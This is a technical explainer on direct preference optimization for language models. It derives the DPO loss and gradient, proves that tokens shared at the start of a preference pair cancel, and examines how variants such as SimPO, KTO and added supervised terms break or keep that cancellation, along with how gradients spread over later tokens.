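# Where preference pairs diverge and which tokens direct preference optimization trains

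## How direct preference optimization learns from a pair of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one response to the other. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function that takes a few lines of code.

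The first experiments with DPO used models of up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the best setting of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. In several later comparisons, DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of the accompanying course, Lambert lists the open model Olmo 3 (November 2025) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) among recent examples, though he regards DPO as a way to get a good model, not the best one.

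### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It produces one token at a time. The context is everything the model has read when it predicts a token: the prompt and the response so far. For each context the model computes one number per vocabulary entry, the logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

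π(a | c) = exp(ℓ_a) / Σ_b exp(ℓ_b)

Here π is the model, c is the context, a is the token and ℓ_a is its logit. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one, and a token can gain probability only if others lose some. A special token marks the end of the response, and the model predicts it like any other token.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each in its own context. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on,

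log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | c_t)

where c_t is the prompt together with the first t − 1 tokens of the response.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the response is "The capital is Canberra." and, for simplicity, each word is one token. The response then has six tokens, including the full stop and the end marker. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the response has a probability of about 0.175 and a log-probability of about −1.74. This log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and "Canberra" contributes −0.51.

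DPO computes such a sum from a response already in the dataset, without having the model generate any text. The software runs the model on that response and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given the text before it.

Ordinary language-model training increases this sum for text in a corpus. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on good example answers, does the same for those answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes both as giving every token a coefficient of 1, whatever its quality. Such training can show a model what to imitate, but not that one answer is better than another.

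### Preferences as differences in reward

A preference pair supplies that missing information. It consists of two responses to one prompt, one labeled chosen (the preferred response, written y⁺ here) and the other rejected (y⁻). Rafailov and colleagues took their dialogue pairs from a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two alternative replies and a label showing which one a human preferred. In much current preference data, the labels come from a strong language model instead.

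To learn from verdicts one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a hidden reward r(x, y) for every response and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

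RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs under this assumption. Then it trains the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the language model from before this training, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the model being trained. Without the penalty, the model could drift to strange text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

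### The loss and where it comes from

DPO keeps the reference model and β but drops the separate reward model. Its basic quantity is the log-ratio of a response, which is the response's log-probability under the trained model minus that under the reference model. A positive log-ratio means that training has made the response more probable. The margin Δ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one:

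Δ = [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(βΔ)

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

Rafailov and colleagues obtained this loss by solving the RLHF problem on paper. For any reward r, the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

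The best model is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β [log π_opt(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both responses of a pair and cancels, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The probability of the observed preference is then σ(βΔ). Replacing π_opt with the trainable model and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the loss above.

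The step loses no generality as long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function then equals β times a log-ratio, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimization still assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In the Australian example, suppose the rejected response is "The capital is Sydney." and the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3 after the shared opening. Suppose training changes these to 0.8 and 0.1 and leaves all other probabilities the same. The chosen response then has a log-ratio of log(0.8 / 0.6) ≈ 0.29 and the rejected one log(0.1 / 0.3) ≈ −1.10, so the margin is about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. With β = 0.5, the same change in probabilities lowers it to 0.405.

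The smaller β is, the further the model has to move to fit the same preferences. Suppose that annotators would pick the chosen response nine times out of ten. To match them, βΔ must reach log 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the margin Δ must be 4.4, which means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow 81-fold compared with the reference model. At β = 0.1, their default, the margin must be 22, and the odds must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

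That figure is modest for long responses, though it looks absurdly large for two answers that differ in one word. A margin of 22 spread evenly over 200 tokens is 0.11 per token, which changes each token's probability by about a tenth. The margin is a sum of many token terms, and the loss does not specify how the total is divided among them.

### The gradient

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows what a pair actually teaches. The derivation takes two steps. The logistic function has the derivative σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z). The derivative of −log σ(z) is therefore −σ(−z), and with z = βΔ the chain rule gives

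∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) ∇Δ

Next comes the gradient of the margin. The reference model is frozen, so its two log-probabilities are constants and drop out:

∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

(The appendix in which Rafailov and colleagues derive this formula has a sign reversed inside σ. The version in their main text agrees with the one given here.)

A training step goes against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket, β σ(−βΔ), sets the size of this change. When training begins, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and σ(0) is one half. Every pair therefore starts with the same weight of β/2, no matter how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. As training proceeds, pairs that the model already orders correctly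 lose weight. The factor σ(−βΔ) is 0.1 for a correctly ordered pair at βΔ = 2.2 and 0.9 for a wrongly ordered pair at βΔ = −2.2.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried an objective without this weighting, which simply raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On the summarisation task, the resulting model's text degenerated into repeating the word "when". They attributed this to the unconstrained pressure to make rejected responses less likely. In DPO, that pressure weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero, because the loss on a single pair keeps falling however large the margin becomes.

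The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Training can therefore lower the loss while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls more. This is usually called likelihood displacement. Lambert shows it when training a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened even though the log-probability of the chosen responses could drift down.

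### One label, many tokens

The derivation so far treats each response as a single object. This matches how people give feedback, since an annotator reads two finished answers and picks one. Judging every token would be slow and often meaningless, because the merit of an opening such as "The capital is" depends on how the sentence continues. The preference label therefore applies to the whole response, as does the reward r(x, y) in the Bradley–Terry model. In reinforcement learning, this is a bandit problem, in which the learner makes one choice and receives one reward for it.

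The model, however, has no single setting for the probability of a response. It has only the probabilities of tokens in contexts. Substituting the sum from above for each log-probability turns the gradient into

∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) [Σ_t ∇ log π(y⁺_t | c⁺_t) − Σ_t ∇ log π(y⁻_t | c⁻_t)]

Each token of the chosen response now has a term of its own, and so does each token of the rejected one. The coefficient in front is the same for all of them apart from the sign, as Wang and colleagues point out. The terms are simply added, without division by the length of the response, so a 400-token response supplies twice as many of them as a 200-token response. (Some variants, such as SimPO, do divide by length.)

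In classical RLHF, the reward also arrives only at the end of the response, but PPO trains an additional model, the critic, to estimate how well an unfinished response is likely to turn out. PPO uses these estimates to credit some tokens more than others. DPO has no critic. It receives one binary label for the pair and applies it equally to every token term.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO without the bandit view, for a model that writes token by token. It assumes that each token earns its own reward and that annotators compare the totals. The resulting loss is the same as under the bandit view, with each log-ratio written as a sum over tokens. The only left-over term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels between the two responses. The whole-response loss is therefore compatible with rewards for individual tokens, and one can read such rewards out of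 a trained model. These rewards may not be correct, though, because the label constrains only the difference between the two totals, and many different assignments of reward to tokens produce the same total.

In the Australian pair, the gradient has twelve token terms, six from each response, but the annotator objected to only one word. The terms for "The capital is" occur in both sums with identical contexts and opposite signs, so they cancel. The terms for "Canberra" and "Sydney" remain, as do those for the full stops and end markers, which are the same tokens in both responses but follow different contexts. Two real answers of 200 tokens each may diverge after the first word and leave nearly 400 terms uncancelled, most of which have little to do with why the annotator preferred one answer. Which of those tokens receive the training signal, and how much does each get?

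## Why shared opening tokens drop out of the loss

When both responses in a pair open with the same tokens, those tokens contribute no term to the DPO loss. In the Australian pair, "The capital is" dropped out of the gradient because its terms already cancel in the margin Δ, whatever the model's parameters are.

Let k be the first position where the two responses have different tokens or where one of them ends. The k − 1 tokens before it are the shared prefix. If the data include end markers, an ending is already a differing token, because one response has the marker where the other continues. The condition about endings is needed only when software has dropped the markers, for example by truncating long responses.

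### The proof

Write ρ_t for the log-ratio of a single token:

ρ_t = log π(y_t | c_t) − log π_ref(y_t | c_t)

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the margin is Δ = Σ_t ρ⁺_t − Σ_t ρ⁻_t. Splitting both sums at k gives

Δ = [Σ_{t<k} ρ⁺_t − Σ_{t<k} ρ⁻_t] + [Σ_{t≥k} ρ⁺_t − Σ_{t≥k} ρ⁻_t]

Now take any position t before k. Both responses have the same token there. They also have the same prompt and the same earlier tokens, so the contexts c⁺_t and c⁻_t are identical. A language model's probability for a token depends on the context and the parameters and on nothing else. The trained model therefore has one value of log π(y_t | c_t), whichever response the software is scoring, and the reference model has one value of its own. So ρ⁺_t = ρ⁻_t, the left-hand bracket is zero, and

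Δ = Σ_{t≥k} ρ⁺_t − Σ_{t≥k} ρ⁻_t

Because this is true for every setting of the parameters, differentiating can't bring the missing terms back:

∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) [Σ_{t≥k} ∇ log π(y⁺_t | c⁺_t) − Σ_{t≥k} ∇ log π(y⁻_t | c⁻_t)]

The factor σ(−βΔ) doesn't contain the prefix tokens' log-ratios either. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cancellation for pairs of nearly identical database records.

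Descriptions of DPO often omit this cancellation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that gradient flows through every token position of both responses, without masking. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β as scaling every token identically. Both descriptions are accurate for each sum on its own, but subtracting one sum from the other cancels every term before k.

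The model still uses the shared tokens as context when it predicts later ones. Their probabilities can also change during training, because the network uses the same parameters at every position. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under special assumptions about the model, that the log-probabilities of chosen tokens before the differing one stay the same to first order after a DPO step. The cancellation holds without those assumptions, but it applies only to the terms of the loss.

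### Moving the prefix into the prompt

Moving the shared opening into the prompt doesn't change the loss or its gradient. Suppose the prompt becomes "What is the capital of Australia? The capital is" and the two responses become "Canberra." and "Sydney." DPO software scores only response tokens, so it now adds up log-ratios from the old position k onwards. By the formula above, that sum equals the original margin.

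The shared opening cancels for the same reason Z(x) does in the derivation of DPO. Once the opening is treated as part of the prompt, any reward for it is the same for both responses. The pair therefore provides no evidence about whether "The capital is" was a good way to begin, which only a pair with different openings can provide.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that partway through training, the tokens of the two responses have the following log-ratios. The end markers, not shown, have log-ratios of zero.

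| Position | Chosen token | Log-ratio | Rejected token | Log-ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | +0.20 | The | +0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | capital | −0.10 | capital | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | is | +0.05 | is | +0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Canberra | +0.70 | Sydney | −0.90 | +1.60 |
| 5 | . | 0.00 | . | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | | +0.85 | | −0.73 | +1.58 |

(The reference model here must be less sure of the answer than the one in the earlier example. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.35 and "Sydney" 0.50, the trained model gives them about 0.70 and 0.20.)

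The margin is 1.58. With β = 0.1, the factor σ(−βΔ) is σ(−0.158), or about 0.46, and the loss is about 0.617. From position 4 onwards, the update pushes each token's log-probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, with a coefficient of 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.046.

If the first three log-ratios are instead −2.00, −1.00 and −0.50, the chosen response's total falls to −2.80 and the rejected one's to −4.38. The margin is still 1.58, so the loss and the coefficients don't change. But the chosen response is now about 16 times less likely than under the reference model, whereas before it was more than twice as likely. This is one way likelihood displacement can go unopposed, because plain DPO has no term that would restore a shared opening's probability once it has dropped.

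### Losses that depend only on the margin

DPO has many variants, and a simple test shows which of them keep the cancellation. Let S⁺ and S⁻ be the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response, and let L be any loss computed from these two numbers. The log-probability of a shared token is part of both S⁺ and S⁻. Its coefficient in the gradient is therefore

∂L/∂S⁺ + ∂L/∂S⁻

In DPO, the derivatives of L with respect to S⁺ and S⁻ are −βσ(−βΔ) and +βσ(−βΔ), which sum to zero. They cancel for any loss that depends only on S⁺ − S⁻, because adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged.

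Identity preference optimization (IPO) passes this test. Its loss, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it out, is

L = (Δ − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is a constant that sets a target for the margin. Once the margin exceeds the target, the gradient changes sign and training narrows the gap again. Shared tokens cancel on either side of the target. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, as members of one family, in which different functions are applied to the same margin. Every loss of that form keeps the cancellation.

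Shared opening tokens still cancel under two further changes to the loss. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists the formulas of nine methods, including R-DPO and CPO. R-DPO adds a multiple of the difference in length between the two responses. This term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, and a shared prefix doesn't change it because it lengthens both responses equally. CPO leaves out the reference model when it compares the two responses, so the same proof works with log-probabilities in place of log-ratios.

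Shared opening tokens still cancel when each token's log-ratio is multiplied by a weight w_t that depends only on the position t, such as one that shrinks exponentially along the response. Both copies of a shared token get the same weight, so w_t ρ_t − w_t ρ_t is still zero. But moving the shared prefix into the prompt can now change the loss. If the software counts positions from the start of the response, the first differing token moves from position k to position 1 and gets a different weight. A weight based on relative position, such as t divided by the length of the response, breaks the cancellation when the two responses differ in length.

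### Length normalization

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, which Meng and colleagues intended as a remedy for length bias. It also drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed amount γ. With n⁺ and n⁻ for the two lengths, the loss is

L = −log σ( (β/n⁺) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

A shared token's log-probability again occurs twice inside σ, but now with the factors β/n⁺ and −β/n⁻. What remains is

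β (1/n⁺ − 1/n⁻)

If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, each shared token has a weight of β(0.010 − 0.005) = 0.005β, half the 0.010β of a chosen token after the point of divergence. A shared prefix of 20 tokens then has a total weight of 0.10β, compared with 0.80β for the other 80 chosen tokens and −0.90β for the other 180 rejected ones.

The sign of this residue depends only on which response is longer. Training raises the probability of the shared opening when the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one, and lowers it when the chosen response is longer. Two pairs with the same opening can therefore have opposite effects on its probability, even though neither preference concerns the opening. If the chosen responses in a dataset are mostly longer than the rejected ones, the net effect is to lower the probability of shared openings.

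Whether this does any harm is an open question. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO without length normalization produced longer and worse text, which is a good reason to normalize. But removing normalization changes the weight of every token, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of changing the weight on shared openings.

Moving the prefix into the prompt changes SimPO's loss too. In the example, the lengths fall to 80 and 180, so the weights of the remaining tokens rise from β/100 to β/80 and from β/200 to β/180. The outcome of training therefore depends partly on where the dataset splits the prompt from the response.

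### Token weights that differ between the two sides

Several recent methods weight tokens unequally to concentrate training on the ones that matter. Shared opening tokens still cancel if the weight depends only on the token, its context and its position, since these are the same in both responses. If the weight also depends on the rest of the response, or on whether the response was chosen, each shared token stays in the loss with a net weight of w⁺_t − w⁻_t, the difference between its weights in the chosen and rejected responses.

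*GAW-PO* (2026) uses the ordinary log-ratio for the chosen response and gives each rejected token a weight that can reduce its penalty but never increase it. A shared token with a weight of 0.3 on the rejected side would thus keep 0.7 of the usual upward push. *2D-DPO* (2024) scores segments of the chosen and rejected responses separately. If "The capital is Canberra." has a weight of 0.9 and "The capital is Sydney." has a weight of 0.2, the three shared words keep a net upward weight of 0.7, even though the segments differ only in the name of the city.

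*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts from SimPO and trains only on tokens whose probability is below the average for their response. In one pair from the paper, both answers begin "The numbers arranged in descending order would be" before they diverge. If one of these shared words has a probability of 0.6, and the average is 0.7 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the word counts only in the chosen answer, so its contribution isn't canceled. Even a word that counts in both answers usually doesn't cancel completely, because ConfPO divides by the number of selected tokens in each answer, and these numbers usually differ.

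### Added supervised terms

Many developers add ordinary supervised training on the chosen response to the preference loss, so that its probability doesn't fall. In Meng and colleagues' list, CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF all contain the extra term −λ log π(y⁺ | x). It has no counterpart on the rejected side, so every shared token gets an upward push of size λ. (TAB-PO restricts its supervised term to chosen tokens below a confidence threshold, but these can include shared ones.)

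The supervised loss can have a large effect on shared tokens. With λ = 1 and the loss summed over tokens, each shared token has a coefficient of 1, while DPO at β = 0.1 starts with a coefficient of 0.05 for each token after the divergence. If the software instead averages the supervised loss over a 400-token response, each shared token's coefficient is only 0.0025. Experiments reported with the same λ may therefore train their shared prefixes very differently.

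Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give some evidence in *Marco-o1 v2* that this point matters in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning paths from a search tree, where two paths often share their first steps. They worried that the shared tokens would distract from the differences, so they set those tokens' entries in the loss mask to zero. They attributed part of their improvement to the mask.

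For the preference term, this can't be right. Yin and colleagues used a conservative version of DPO, which allows for a small probability ε that a label is wrong:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ)

The preference loss depends only on Δ, so the masked terms had already cancelled. However, the mask was the last of several additions, and it came right after a supervised loss on the chosen response. If the mask also covered the supervised loss, it changed training, because the model was no longer trained to reproduce the shared steps. If it covered only the preference loss, any difference in the scores came from chance or software details.

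Scores were mixed after Yin and colleagues added the mask. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.0% on the MATH benchmark and from 8.6% to 12.6% on Blocksworld, a planning task. It fell from 10.0% to 8.0% on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, and from 78.9% to 77.2% on a test of following English instructions. The drop on AIME is about one problem, and the gain on MATH is 12 problems out of 500. These results are weak evidence that masking a shared prefix helps, and they provide no evidence that it helps plain DPO.

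### Losses without pairs

KTO learns from single responses that carry a label of good or bad. For one good and one bad response its loss is

L = −λ⁺ σ(βS⁺ − z) − λ⁻ σ(z − βS⁻)

where λ⁺ and λ⁻ are fixed weights and z, treated here as a constant, is β times the average KL divergence from the reference model. (Meng and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term, which would make the bad response more likely.) The loss depends on S⁺ and S⁻ separately. If the dataset contains only one of the two responses, there is no second copy of the opening to cancel against.

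Even when both responses are present, the cancellation is usually incomplete. The push on each response is proportional to the slope of σ, which is 0.25 at zero and smaller on either side. At the start of training, S⁺, S⁻ and z are all zero, so with equal weights the shared tokens do cancel. Suppose that later S⁺ is −20 and S⁻ is −60, with β = 0.1 and, for simplicity, z still zero. The slopes are then about 0.105 for the good response and 0.0025 for the bad one, so the net upward push on a shared token is about 98% of the push on the good response's other tokens.

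### When identical text gets different numbers

The proof also assumes that the software computes the same log-probability for a shared token in both responses. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, violates this assumption. Software normally processes the two responses as separate sequences with different parts switched off, so the two log-probabilities of a shared token differ slightly. Either can be higher, so the differences mostly average out over many steps. They don't cancel exactly because the same noise affects σ(−βΔ). Dropout therefore adds noise to the training of shared tokens but has hardly any consistent effect on their probabilities. Rounding errors can do the same on a smaller scale.

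Tokenization causes a different problem, because the position k counts tokens, not letters. Yoon and colleagues mention that their tokenizer splits "22" into two digits. With that tokenizer, the answers 22 and 25 share their first token and diverge at the second. With a tokenizer that gives each number a single token, they diverge at the first. The proof holds in both cases, but k isn't always where a reader would place it.

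A more serious failure occurs when software splits the same opening text into different tokens for each response. This can happen if one response is stored as the tokens a model generated and the other as text that the software tokenizes again. After the first mismatch the contexts differ, so later tokens don't cancel even where the text is identical. Someone who moves a shared prefix into the prompt should move tokens rather than characters, because retokenizing the shortened responses can change how their first words are split.

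### Computing the shared part once

The usual DPO software runs the model on the prompt twice, once with each response. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, remove this duplication. Each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the model's internal values for the prompt are the same whichever response follows. Wang and Hegde put the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response into one sequence, and block the rejected response from using information from the chosen one. They also number the rejected tokens as if the rejected response came directly after the prompt.

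This raised training throughput by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 on six datasets, without affecting how the loss converged. The speedup was 1.47 times on a dataset where the prompt was typically about six times as long as a response, and 1.11 times on UltraFeedback, where the prompt was less than half as long as a response. With several examples packed into each sequence, most of the speedups were between 1.3 and 1.6 times.

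Wang and Hegde's method shares only the prompt, but the mathematics also allows sharing the opening tokens that the two responses have in common. For plain DPO, the software would find k and treat everything before it as prompt. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and each response has 300, of which the first 200 are shared. The usual method processes 800 tokens. Sharing the prompt reduces this to 700, and also sharing the common response tokens reduces it to 500. The savings could be large for pairs cut from a search tree, but would be almost nothing for responses that diverge after a few words.

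The extension would also work for SimPO if the software kept the shared tokens' log-probabilities and the original lengths for the two averages. With dropout, it would restore the exact cancellation in DPO, because both responses would use the same pass over the shared tokens. Position k − 1 would need care because the network's output there predicts both of the first differing tokens. In the Australian pair, a single softmax after "The capital is" gives the probabilities of both "Canberra" and "Sydney".

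## What the update does at and after the first differing token

At the first differing token, the DPO gradient raises the logit of the chosen token, lowers the logit of the rejected token by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged. After that position, the two responses have different contexts, and the size of the gradient at each token depends mostly on the probability the model assigns to that token.

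### One softmax, two tokens

The derivative of the softmax explains the first result. If the logit of token b rises slightly, the log-probability of token a changes at the rate

∂ log π(a | c) / ∂ℓ_b = 1[a = b] − π(b | c)

where 1[a = b] is 1 when a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise. Over the whole vocabulary, these rates form the vector e_a − p. Here e_a has a 1 in the place of token a and zeros elsewhere, and p lists the model's probabilities in this context.

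In the Australian pair, "Canberra" and "Sydney" both follow "The capital is", so they share one vector p. With w for the chosen token (the winner) and l for the rejected one (the loser), the gradient of the margin with respect to the logits at position k is

(e_w − p) − (e_l − p) = e_w − e_l

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the logit gradient of the loss for a token of the chosen response as −βσ(−βΔ)(1[v = y_t] − π(v | c_t)) for each vocabulary entry v. This formula is complete at positions after k, the first position where the responses differ. At k, the gradient also includes the rejected token's term, and the probabilities cancel. The factor in parentheses then becomes +1 for "Canberra", −1 for "Sydney", and zero for every other token, including "Melbourne".

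An untouched logit doesn't mean an unchanged probability. Suppose that training can set the logits of each context freely. (A real network computes them from shared parameters, but free logits isolate the direct effect of the loss.) A small step adds η to the chosen logit and subtracts η from the rejected one, where η is the learning rate times βσ(−βΔ). The logarithm of the softmax denominator then changes by about η(p_w − p_l). Subtracting this from each token's logit change gives the changes in log-probability:

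- chosen token: η(1 − p_w + p_l)
- rejected token: −η(1 + p_w − p_l)
- any other token: η(p_l − p_w)

| p_w | p_l | Chosen | Rejected | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | +1.30η | −0.70η | +0.30η |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | +1.00η | −1.00η | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.70η | −1.30η | −0.30η |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.15η | −1.85η | −0.85η |

The gap between the chosen and the rejected token grows by 2η in every row. While "Sydney" is still more probable than "Canberra", the step mostly raises the probability of "Canberra" and slightly raises that of "Melbourne". Once "Canberra" has a probability of 0.90, the same step mostly lowers the probabilities of the other tokens.

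When the logits are free parameters, the update can never lower the chosen token's probability at position k, because p_w is at most 1. Any likelihood displacement must therefore come from other positions or from shared parameters. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* reaches the same conclusion about the direction of the change, although the signs of p_w and p_l are reversed in its theorem. With those reversed signs, the first row would give +0.70η for the chosen token, which is still an increase.

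A chosen response that stops at k, where the rejected one continues, trains the model to stop there.

The vector e_w − e_l has length √2, or about 1.41, regardless of the model's probabilities or the annotator's reason for the preference. If one answer begins with "Sure" and the other with "The", the update applies this full vector at the opening word, even when the annotator chose between the answers because of a factual error three paragraphs later.

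### The size of later terms

The full stops after "Canberra" and "Sydney" each have their own probability vector p and gradient e_a − p. For a token a with probability p_a, the squared length of this gradient is (1 − p_a)² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of all other tokens. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p_a, so their squares add up to at most (1 − p_a)². The length is therefore between 1 − p_a and √2(1 − p_a).

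A token that the model predicts with probability 0.98 thus has a gradient of length at most 0.028. The limit is 0.14 at probability 0.9 and 0.71 at 0.5. The direct effect on a token's own log-probability is η times the squared length, or at most 0.0008η at probability 0.98. The margin at position k grows by 2η in the same step.

These limits are the same for both responses, but a chosen token's gradient shrinks as training raises its probability, while a rejected token's gradient tends to grow as training lowers its probability. If a rejected token's probability drops from 0.98 to 0.5, its gradient can become 25 times as large, ignoring the change in σ(−βΔ).

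*3D-Properties* (2024) points out that DPO's gradient can become extremely large for a rejected response and very small for a chosen one, but the gradients with respect to single-token logits stay on the same scale. The logit gradients are bounded because they lack the factor of 1/p that makes a derivative with respect to a probability p grow without limit as p approaches zero.

### How much the later tokens dilute the signal

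Gradient dilution is the spreading of an update over tokens that do not determine which response is better. Suppose two answers differ in one word and then continue with 30 identical tokens, each of which the model predicts with a probability of 0.98 in either context. The lengths of the 60 gradients for these identical tokens, 30 in each answer, add up to at most 60 × 0.0283, or 1.70, compared with 1.41 at the position where the answers differ. By this measure, the identical tokens could contribute more to the update than the differing word.

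But 1.70 is a worst case. The lengths add up in full only if all 60 terms move the network's parameters in the same direction. If their directions are unrelated, the combined length is √60 × 0.0283, or about 0.22. (Both figures assume that a logit gradient of a given length moves the parameters about equally far in every context.)

The rejected response's terms also have a minus sign, which matters most when the network represents the two contexts alike. The network computes the logits from a vector called the hidden state, which summarizes the context. In the final layer, a token's gradient is the product of this hidden state and e_a − p. If "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" lead to nearly the same hidden state, the model predicts the full stop with nearly the same probability after both, so the upward push from the chosen response and the downward push from the rejected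 one nearly cancel.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If the hidden states at a pair of full stops have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the predictions there are equal, the pair's two terms partly cancel, leaving 32% of a single term. Thirty such pairs add up to at most 0.27 instead of 1.70. At a cosine similarity of 1, the terms cancel completely, as they would in a shared prefix.

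When the same word appears in both responses with different probabilities, its logit gets a larger push in the response where the word is less probable. Suppose the word has a probability of 0.98 in the chosen response and 0.90 in the rejected one. The pushes on its logit are +0.02 and −0.10, so parameters shared by both contexts get a net push against the word.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* provides some evidence that the gradients from later tokens partly cancel. In its experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to label short statements as positive or negative. When the answers were just the deciding word, the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients quickly turned negative, so subtracting one from the other made them reinforce each other. When identical words followed, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", the cosine was positive, so the gradients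 partly cancelled, and it was higher for longer endings. These answers differ at their first token, so a shared prefix can't explain the positive cosine.

The paper proves that the gradients at k oppose each other when the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens, but they need not do so otherwise. If the two differing tokens have a probability of 0.05 each and a third token has 0.90, their gradients have a cosine of 0.42, because both would lower the third token's logit. The subtraction removes this common part and again leaves e_w − e_l.

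Suppose instead that two models independently wrote long answers of 200 tokens each, and that the model being trained gives 40% of the 400 tokens a probability of 0.4. Each of those 160 tokens has a gradient of length 0.60 to 0.85, and the lengths add up to between 96 and 136, compared with 1.41 at position k. Less of this cancels because the tokens' contexts have little in common. The dilution comes from uncertain tokens, such as a choice between two equally good phrasings, and predictable tokens contribute little.

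### One factor for every token

All token terms also share the factor βσ(−βΔ), where the margin Δ sums over every token from k onwards. Tokens therefore affect one another's training even if they share no parameters. If some tokens separate the two responses easily, Δ grows and the gradient shrinks for all the others, even those the model has learned nothing from. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 30, σ(−βΔ) is 0.047, less than a tenth of its starting value of 0.5.

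The first differing token can enlarge the margin quickly because its contribution is the change in the difference between two logits, which doesn't level off as the model becomes confident. Still, reaching a margin of 30 through a single token would require an extreme change in probability. If "Canberra" rose from 0.35 to 0.70, "Sydney" would have to fall from 0.50 to about one in ten trillion. At β = 0.5, a margin of 6 has the same effect on the factor, and "Sydney" would only have to fall to 0.0025. With a small β, a large margin is more likely to come from a difference that recurs throughout the responses, such as their formatting.

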